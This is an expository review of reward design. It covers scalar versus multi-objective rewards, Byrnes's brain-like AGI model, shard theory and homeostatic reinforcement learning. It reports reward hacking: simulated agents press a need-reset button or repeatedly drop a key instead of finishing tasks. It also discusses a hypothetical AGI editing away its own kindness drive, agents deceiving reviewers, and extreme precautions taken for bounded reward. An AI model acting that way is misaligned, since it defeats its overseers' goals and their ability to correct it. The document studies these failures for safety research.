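The continuity axiom matters most for safety. If an outcome is so bad that no benefit could justify any chance of it, one number is not enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that an agent with this preference needs two numbers: the probability of staying safe and, to decide between equally safe options, the expected reward. A large penalty can only approximate this. With a penalty of 1,000,000, an agent would still accept a one-in-two-million chance of disaster for an extra reward of 1. But an agent that always puts safety first would give up any amount of reward to make disaster very slightly less likely. If nearly every action changes the risk a little, expected reward would hardly ever affect the agent's choices.

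### Objectives and risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied particular kinds of goal instead of general axioms. They proved that a Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining several objectives only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. This excludes maximin, strict priorities and rules that count how many targets a policy meets, except in trivial cases. An earlier workshop paper had a blunter title, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*.

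Skalse and Abate reached a similar result about risk. A cautious person might prefer a certain reward of 5 to a 50 per cent chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The usual way to model this is to maximise the average of a function that flattens out, such as the square root. The certain reward then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But when an agent earns its reward in stages, the first unit adds 1 to the square root of the total and the second adds only about 0.41. Each unit's worth depends on how much the agent already has, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless that information is part of the state. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all possible histories in the same way can differ only in their scale and starting point. Taking the square root of the total keeps the ranking but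 changes more than the scale and starting point, so a Markov reward on the same states can't express it.

These proofs require the reward to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. If a designer only wants one particular policy to come out best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable Markov reward always exists. The designer could reward the actions that policy takes. Skalse and Abate argue for the stricter requirement because, they say, agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones they do find. The designer would also have to solve the problem first to know which actions to reward.

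The proofs don't directly contradict Silver and colleagues on risk either. In *Reward is enough*, the environment may compute the reward from the whole history, so the claim that a scalar can represent caution about risk is defensible in theory. But the claim is false in general for the Markov rewards that most agents receive.

### Learning from one number

Two rewards that express much the same goal can differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them. Abel and colleagues compared two such rewards in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. One gave +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. Their algorithm designed the other to favour two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. An agent using Q-learning found an acceptable policy much faster with the designed reward. The researchers expected this because the algorithm had used full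 knowledge of those policies to construct the reward.

Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, but they conjecture that powerful agents will learn well enough in practice. They also point out that an agent can learn by predicting what it will observe, so a scalar reward doesn't have to be its only source of information.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) concerns language-model agents that search for information before they answer a question. As in GRPO, training compares attempts at the same question, so the agent learns nothing from the outcome if all of them fail equally. The method adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for finding useful information. Suppose all five attempts score 0 for the outcome, but one has made 80 per cent of the possible progress in its search and the others have made none. That attempt's total is 0.2, above the average of 0.04,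 so the agent can learn to search in that way more often.

The bonus can also change the goal. An answer that scores 0.6 and gets no bonus for its search would rank below one that scores 0.5 and gets the full bonus, for a total of 0.75. The researchers kept the bonus small enough that a perfect answer always ranks above a completely wrong one.

A stronger argument for separate rewards is that an agent's priorities can change. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent with a separate value for each reward can adjust at once, as in the Reward Bases model, while one that has seen only the total cannot. This holds even if a scalar reward perfectly expresses the agent's current goal. A developer could instead include the current priorities in the agent's state, but would then have to train it on many different combinations of priorities.

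According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies that train language models on several objectives still combine the objectives into a single number, using fixed weights, weights that change during training, or GDPO.

### Specifying the right number

Even if a suitable reward exists, people may not be able to find it. Abel and colleagues note that it is hard to decide how many dollars a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. They also proved that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose the right reward.

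Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot that must always be able to return to its starting point. It doesn't have to actually return, so the reward must depend on what the robot could do as well as on what it does. In a known building, the designer could penalize every place with no way back. In an unfamiliar building, the designer would first have to find those places by exploring, which was supposed to be the robot's task.

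Vamplew and colleagues argue that difficulties like these make a single reward dangerous. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, enslaves humanity and uses up all resources. They propose that an agent should learn a range of policies, each suited to a different balance between objectives. People would choose one, review the results and change the balance if needed, often without retraining the agent. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should stop safely or ask a person. If it has no time for either, it should report its decision, and because its objectives are separate, people can see which trade-off it made.

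This scheme makes mistakes easier to find and correct, but people still have to define each objective. A pebble collector with a second reward for safety is only as safe as that reward's definition of safety. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive the people reviewing it.

Developers of language models often avoid writing the reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. This model usually gives each answer one score that combines everything people cared about. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links such combined scores to two problems. Training may favour whichever quality is easiest to improve at the expense of others, and a model may find shortcuts that raise its score without making its answers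 better. Separate scores would make the first problem easier to notice but would not by themselves prevent the second, since a model can exploit a flawed measure of helpfulness even if safety is scored separately.

*LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward model for each objective from people's preferences, along with a set of policies for different trade-offs. It does this for continuous control, such as moving a robot, rather than for language models. Other researchers have proposed training language models with a maximin rule, so that they aren't judged only by their average score across people with different preferences. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a mathematical guarantee for this approach, but notes that the guarantee relies on conditions large neural networks don't meet, and that widely used RLHF systems don't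 use the approach.

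## Brain-like AGI: one objective or competing drives, 2021–2026

People who train language models know when they are combining several scores into one number, but anyone who wanted to copy the brain's motivation system would first have to find out whether the brain does the same. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has studied this question since 2021. He thinks developers may eventually build brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses learning and motivation algorithms similar to the brain's, and he wants to know beforehand what would determine such a system's goals.

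Byrnes expects AI to take this route because he doubts that language models can become fully general. Adam Marblestone, who has written about the brain's training signals since 2016, finds the theory promising. But he points out in an essay for Asterisk that if language models do become general, Byrnes's model of the brain will be of little use for AI safety.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

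Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to how each becomes useful. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are close to random early in life and become useful only through learning. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of its circuits. It runs innate reactions such as vomiting and sends the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Midbrain dopamine neurons are in the Steering Subsystem, but many of their axons end in the Learning Subsystem.

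*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of an online series that Byrnes revised in January 2026, explains why the Steering Subsystem needs its own senses. Mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that triggers an escape when it detects an expanding dark blob overhead, which often means a bird is diving at them. Evolution could not have wired the escape circuit to the visual cortex instead, because the cortical neurons that will represent a bird differ from one animal to the next. The same is true of everything else an animal learns about, including debt, which people can find unpleasant even though no gene can pick out the neurons that will represent it.

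Byrnes uses "innate drive" for a component of the reward function that makes something attractive or unpleasant in itself. An AGI would probably need a drive for curiosity, at least early in training, or it would not learn enough to become intelligent. It would not need guilt or sympathy, since some highly capable sociopaths seem to lack such instincts. Developers could also add drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects that an AGI will, by default, have curiosity and whatever drives its developers find useful, but no human social instincts.

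### Three kinds of dopamine signal

In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, a 2021 post, Byrnes proposed that the brain uses dopamine for three kinds of teaching signal.

The first signal is a reward prediction error (RPE) for the animal's overall success. The hypothalamus and brainstem calculate the reward from pain, sweetness, hunger and probably hundreds of other inputs. This signal suits circuits that weigh different kinds of considerations against each other, as in deciding whether to go out in the rain for food.

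The second is an RPE for a reward that concerns only one circuit. Byrnes compares the brain to a spaceship with a pilot and a gunner. If the pilot's performance on a flight is worth +1 and the gunner's is worth −1, the total is 0, and neither can learn anything from it. Both can improve if they are scored separately. His clearest example is the songbird's error signal for its own singing. He also suggests that the tail of the striatum helps to train visual attention. Spotting a lion in the grass is bad news for the animal, but the circuit that drew attention to the lion worked correctly and should receive a positive signal. This would explain why threats raise dopamine there, but not why mice avoided a water port after researchers stimulated the dopamine axons in that region.

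The third is a supervised signal, which gives the correct output instead of a score. If something hits an animal on the head, a simple circuit can determine in hindsight that the animal should have flinched a moment earlier. Simple circuits can also produce such signals for salivating, releasing stress hormones and other involuntary reactions, but not for most voluntary behaviour, such as choosing what to say in an argument.

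Byrnes compares the signals to what a student might learn when a teacher hands back a multiple-choice test. The analogy works roughly like this:

| Dopamine signal | What the student learns | Example in an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Overall RPE | The grade for the whole test | The meal was better than expected |
| Local RPE | The grade for one section | That note sounded wrong |
| Supervised signal | The correct answer to one question | You should have flinched |

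Only the local errors require additional rewards. A supervised signal adds another error, but it does not give the animal anything more to pursue.

Byrnes later added a notice to the post saying that it contains important errors and that he has left it up as a record of his progress. He now considers almost everything it says about neuroanatomy at least partly wrong, but mostly stands by its arguments for why a brain would benefit from supervised signals and more than one reward. His later series also cited Engelhard and colleagues' virtual-maze recordings as evidence, but he dropped them after Nathaniel Daw convinced him that they had a different explanation.

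### How a thought gets its score

The current version of the model describes how the brain evaluates thoughts. Byrnes uses "thoughts" to mean plans, memories and anything else the cortex is doing. Suppose someone sitting downstairs feels cold.

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll go upstairs and put on a sweater".
2. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, respond to it. Each predicts one signal from the Steering Subsystem. One might predict a sweet taste, another goosebumps and another crying. Together their outputs form a scorecard for the thought.
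3. Hardwired circuits in the Steering Subsystem combine the scorecard with direct information about pain, hunger and so on. They produce a single overall verdict, called valence, on how good or bad the thought is.
4. If the valence is high, the thought lasts and can control the muscles. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. Each predictor adjusts towards the signal it should have predicted, and the cortex learns to produce thoughts with higher valence.

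The scorecard allows innate circuits to respond to things that were not present when those circuits evolved. A predictor only has to learn that warmth tends to follow when the neurons for "sweater" are active, so no gene has to identify those neurons.

One of the predictors predicts the valence itself. While the person climbs the stairs, the Steering Subsystem has no direct evidence about whether the plan is working, so it uses this prediction as the valence. If the prediction is 0.6, the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits detect warmth and might set the valence to 0.8. The error of +0.2 then raises the prediction for next time.

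This resembles TD learning, but the prediction is closer to the next value that innate circuits set independently than to the total of all future rewards. Suppose a stubbed toe hurts at −1 per second, for 20 seconds on one occasion and 40 on another. Without discounting, the totals are −20 and −40, but the next value is −1 both times. Byrnes prefers his version partly because people don't remember the longer pain as twice as bad. The evidence is informal, and he doesn't think much depends on the choice.

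The rats that went straight to a salty lever when they lacked salt show why the other predictors matter. Suppose a rat thinks of approaching the lever. The valence guess is −0.8 because the solution has always tasted horrible, and another predictor gives a 0.9 chance of tasting salt. If the rat has enough salt, the valence remains −0.8 and the rat stays away. If it is short of salt, a hardwired circuit combines the expected taste with the body's need and changes the valence to, say, +0.7. In the Reward Bases model, the brain stores a value for salt, whereas in Byrnes's model it stores a prediction of the taste and innate circuits assign the value.

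The main system therefore has many predictions and errors but only one overall evaluation. Byrnes also accepts that the brain has narrower reward systems, like the songbird's, but his series mostly leaves them out.

### Ten hours to divide

One reader suggested to Byrnes that evolution might have built several independent systems, each with its own reward, such as an old one for sugar and a newer one for status. Byrnes replied that a person deciding between the couch and the gym has to do one or the other, so the brain must somehow weigh every consideration together. He could not think of a way to do this without a single signal. He argued that even a bacterium that seeks food and avoids toxins probably has to combine the two measurements to decide when to change direction.

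This is a good argument for a single ranking at the moment of choice, but not for a single reward, since an agent like Russell and Zimdars's can keep separate values and combine them only when it acts.

Byrnes's stronger point is that an agent with one objective can still divide its time between several drives. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between finding food and enjoying company. The table compares two objectives, using natural logarithms.

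| Hours on food | Hours on company | log(food) + log(company) | 2 × food + company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −∞ | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 12 |

With the logarithms, each extra hour on one activity adds less than the hour before, so the best division is 5 hours on each. Doubling the weight on food would change this to about 6.7 hours on food and 3.3 on company. With the simple weighted sum, an hour on food is always worth twice as much as an hour of company, so the agent spends all 10 hours on food.

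Both objectives are scalar. If an animal ate for a while and then looked for company, an observer couldn't tell whether it had two competing drives or one objective with diminishing returns. Seeing the animal pursue only food or only company wouldn't help either, because an animal with two drives might always follow the stronger one.

### Why the two subsystems are not rivals

Byrnes thinks that even a hunger striker's wish for political freedom must ultimately come from innate drives. He therefore rejects the view that the Steering Subsystem is the source of primitive urges and the Learning Subsystem is the true self that resists them. A learning algorithm does not start to care about justice by itself, just as a game-playing program such as DeepMind's MuZero would go on acting at random if its reward were always 0. The Steering Subsystem is also not only a source of selfish urges, since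 researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting as well as ones that control aggression.

Byrnes compares the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem to two gears in one machine. Neither could be an agent without the other. The Learning Subsystem can't keep a thought for long if the Steering Subsystem gives that thought a low valence, and the Steering Subsystem has no plans and no understanding of the world.

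The hunger striker still has a conflict, but it is between innate drives, and one of them has an advantage. Byrnes suggests that thinking about oneself tends to bring up how one looks to others, which engages social instincts such as pride. Plans to control one's future behaviour involve thinking about oneself, so they usually favour the social drive. For example, people publicly promise to keep fasting, but hardly anyone takes steps in advance to make sure they will give in and eat.

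### A theory that fits almost any recording

Byrnes remarked in 2021 that almost any correlation between a dopamine neuron and an animal's behaviour would probably be consistent with his picture. A reader objected that a good theory should rule out some otherwise plausible patterns of firing. Byrnes conceded that the passage had problems, but said it was worth explaining how he would account for the dozens of dopamine signals researchers had found, since the simplest theory of the 1990s predicted only one. He added that many other theories also predict a variety of signals and that no serious researcher still believes the simplest one.

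The reply defends the model against a theory that has few supporters left, but gives no reason to prefer the model to current competitors such as the feature-specific RPE. The supervised signals look easier to test. If certain dopamine neurons train a predictor for flinching, stimulating them in a given situation should later make the animal flinch more readily there, without making it seek out or avoid the place. Greenstreet and colleagues found something similar in the tail of the striatum, where stimulation changed later choices but not place preferences.

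Marblestone gives several reasons to take the model seriously. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. This is what we might expect to see if the animal trained many predictors separately. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help control the need for company after isolation, and others that control mating. But Marblestone also says the details are far from validated. Working out where the predictors are and how social instincts produce their signals might require very large brain-mapping projects.

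### Thousands of cell types and one reward function

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) supports the division into two subsystems with new maps of the mouse brain that sort neurons by the genes they express. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain enormous numbers of neurons but mostly repeat the same types. The greatest variety is in deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The paper's explanation is that a general learning system can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, much as developers enlarge a neural network, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuit.

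Stimulation experiments link some of these cells to particular drives. In rodents, activating different cell groups can cause thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity.

The paper describes the Steering Subsystem as converting many evolutionary pressures into a common currency of pleasure, pain and drive, and compares it with AlphaZero's single reward for winning or losing. The paper also calls it a "high-dimensional biological 'reward function'", which need not mean a vector of rewards, because a function can have many inputs and one output. This view is close to Byrnes's single valence, which is unsurprising because the paper credits him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems.

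The cell counts make it likely that the brain's reward depends on many specialised circuits, but they are weak evidence about whether those circuits produce one number or several. Swallowing, for example, needs elaborate circuits to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, and those circuits add to the variety of cells without adding a goal. Even if every drive had its own cell type, the brain could combine their signals before or after learning.

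### Values that experience builds

Shard theory expects several competing influences for a different reason. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which defines shards as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular situations. If a friend smiles after a joke, for instance, the brain's reward circuitry strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time this builds a friendship shard, which favours spending time with the friend.

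Pope and Turner's other main example, which *shard theory is it true for humans* retells, is a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, and eventually to work out where it might be. Later, a juice shard raises the chance of any plan that seems to lead to juice, which the theory describes as bidding. If a child's juice shard bids 3 for fetching a drink in the kitchen and the friendship shard bids 2 for playing outside, the child fetches the drink. At the playground, the bids might be 1 and 4, so the child keeps playing. The reward circuitry is the same in both places, but different learned influences are active.

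Shard theory therefore doesn't need several rewards. It takes the innate reward circuitry to be fairly crude and puts most of the variety in what the animal learns from it. Modular agents such as those of Dulberg and colleagues put the variety in the rewards themselves:

| View | Rewards | What the agent learns | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's main system | One verdict from many innate circuits | A guess at the verdict and many other predictions | Keeps or drops one thought at a time |
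| Modular agents | One for each need | A value for each need | Takes the action with the highest total |
| Shard theory | Crude innate reward circuitry | Many influences that depend on the situation | Follows the plan with the strongest bids |

The views overlap, and a brain could have one innate verdict and still learn conflicting habits from it. Byrnes puts more weight on elaborate innate social drives, whereas Pope and Turner argue that most human values are not complicated drives specified by genes. Critics object that Pope and Turner's account leaves out too much of what behavioural science has found. One pointed out that political attitudes are partly heritable. A defender replied that genes might affect how a brain region learns without specifying any attitude, much as mathematical ability is heritable although evolution can hardly have selected for algebra.

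Shard theory is also hard to test. A person's shards are supposed to depend on their whole history of rewards, so researchers who don't know that history could fit almost any set of values to the theory. Researchers could test it better by training several artificial agents with the same reward but different early experiences. The theory would gain support if the agents later kept different priorities in a situation where the same behaviour earned all of them the most reward.

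### Drives that can be satisfied

Pope was asked on the AXRP podcast (2023) whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise a coherent goal or have a mishmash of desires that vary with the situation. Much of the hope that brain-like motivation would be safer depends on the second possibility. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes evolution's solution as a system of checks and balances between opposing drives, and suggests that AI may be hard to align because it lacks such a rich objective. Byrnes's plan, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes it, is to work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and build them into an AGI.

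Having many drives is not enough. People have many and still overeat refined sugar, which the 2026 paper compares to an AI exploiting a flaw in its reward. The important difference may be that some drives can be satisfied. A thirsty animal stops drinking once it has had enough. The logarithms in the 10-hour example don't have this property, because another hour of food always adds some value.

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2011, the reward is the reduction in a drive. Suppose the drive is the sum of the squared needs, and an animal has a hunger of 3 and a loneliness of 1. The drive is 9 + 1 = 10. Reducing hunger by 1 lowers it to 4 + 1 = 5, for a reward of 5. Reducing loneliness by 1 instead lowers it to 9, for a reward of 1. The animal therefore attends to hunger first. Once both needs reach 0, it can gain no more reward until they grow again.

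*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives a method for turning a class of such problems into ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent tracks what it has accumulated so far. For homeostasis, the method gives exactly the reward that Keramati and Gutkin designed.

A limit on reward should weaken an AI's incentive to take extreme actions, but it doesn't rule them out. Suppose an AI gets 1 if a warehouse holds at least 100 boxes and 0 otherwise. It has the boxes and is 99 per cent sure they will stay. Installing cameras would make it 99.9 per cent sure, which adds 0.009 to its expected reward, and hiring guards would add another 0.0009. If nothing else matters to the AI, it has a reason to do both and then look for further precautions. With a penalty of 0.01 for each measure, it would do neither. A drive that can be satisfied is therefore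 safer if the agent is also penalized for effort and side effects.

### An agent that could reset its needs

An agent might also satisfy a drive without doing what the drive was for. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and a homeostatic reward based on three needs, which were seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Each homeostatic reward equaled the reduction in the drive, so these rewards could total at most 0.75.

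In some training runs, Metoyer gave the agent an extra action that reset all three needs to 0. An ideal agent would use it once or twice and still go to the goal, because doing both earned at least 1.46 even in the hardest layouts checked. The agents learned something much worse:

| World | Runs that learned the task without the reset | Runs that learned it with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
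| Key, locked door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With the reset available in the first world, the agents usually found the key but seldom opened the door. Most episodes lasted nearly the full 640 steps. The agents kept their needs low and earned about 0.7 in total, less than half of what was possible. Their choices stayed close to random, with no strong preference for the reset button. When needs grew slowly, they pressed it less often than a random agent would.

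The homeostatic reward was useful as long as the agent could not tamper with it. Under one training setting, 11 of 20 runs learned the task from the goal reward alone, and all 20 learned it when the needs were added. When the agent could also press the reset, only 1 run learned the task. A penalty of 0.01 per press raised this only to 3 runs, but a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20.

Some agents without the reset found another shortcut, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. Each pick-up relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, so the agents earned far less than they could have. In the key, door and goal world, this became a lasting habit in none of 20 runs when needs grew slowly, but in 18 of 20 when they grew about five times as fast. In the other world, agents that started doing it nearly always stopped.

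Metoyer's result points to a problem with learning, because the reward still favoured finishing the task. A cap limits what an agent can gain from a shortcut, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything better. The agents were small and trained with one standard algorithm, and the reset was one of only seven actions, so they were bound to find it early. The experiment also couldn't measure whether bounded drives make behaviour less extreme, which is the main benefit their advocates hope for. Metoyer cites a set of simulated worlds by Pihlakas and Pyykkö that focus on homeostatic and bounded objectives, and these would be a natural place to test for that benefit.

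### Drives that an agent could rewrite

A brain-like AGI might be able to change its own Steering Subsystem. Byrnes sees nothing in his model to prevent this. The Learning Subsystem could produce the thought of altering the innate circuits, and the predictors would score it like any other thought. The innate circuits might then give it a high valence without any understanding of what the change would do.

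Whether an agent would want to remove one of its drives depends on how it judges the future. The agent that maximises log(food) + log(company) would keep its interest in company, because without it, its future self would spend all 10 hours on food, the worst possible result under its present objective.

Now suppose the agent's priorities change during the day and it judges everything by its current priorities. In the morning it gives food three times the weight of company and prefers to spend 7.5 hours of each day on food. In the evening the weights are reversed and it prefers 2.5 hours. If it gets the chance in the morning to fix its priorities permanently, it will choose 7.5 hours. An agent that also took account of its evening priorities would have no reason to do this. The number of drives matters less here than whether the agent takes account of needs it doesn't currently feel.

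The example of the hunger striker suggests that some drives would have an advantage when drives conflict. If drives connected to an agent's picture of itself influence more of its long-term planning, they are more likely to determine how it changes itself. An AGI whose kindness drive responded only to people in front of it might remove that drive, much as a hunger striker overrules hunger.

Some supporters of shard theory are more hopeful. They expect any sophisticated learner to have internal conflicts and to develop ways of managing them, as people do. A person who values friendship can reject a drug that would bring constant pleasure, because the friendship shard weighs against plans that would make them stop caring about friends. Rejecting the drug requires foreseeing that result. Metoyer's agents did not plan ahead, so their failure doesn't show that a more capable agent would make the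 same choice.

### Reading the scorecard

Separate signals might at least make an AGI easier to inspect. Suppose it considers two plans that both have a valence of 0.6. The scorecard predicts human approval worth 0.6 and no harm for the first plan, and approval worth 0.9 and harm worth −0.3 for the second. Someone would need to see the separate entries to know that the second plan is the harmful one and stop it. Vamplew and colleagues make a similar case for keeping an agent's objectives separate.

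In 2021 Byrnes wrote that such additional predictions seemed very important for understanding and controlling a brain-like AGI. He said he didn't know which ones to use or where the correct answers for training them would come from. A predictor for flinching is easy to train because a blow to the head is easy to detect, but no simple detector exists for whether a plan respects someone's wishes. Developers might train a predictor on whether people smile, but it would predict smiles, including those of people the AGI had deceived.

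A predictor's label also describes only the signal that trained it. In one of Byrnes's examples, the thought of kittens shivering in the rain activates a predictor of crying. An observer who saw only the scorecard would know that the person was thinking of something sad, but not that it involved kittens. An AGI's explicit goals and its plans for reaching them would likewise be in the Learning Subsystem, and developers would need other methods to find them.
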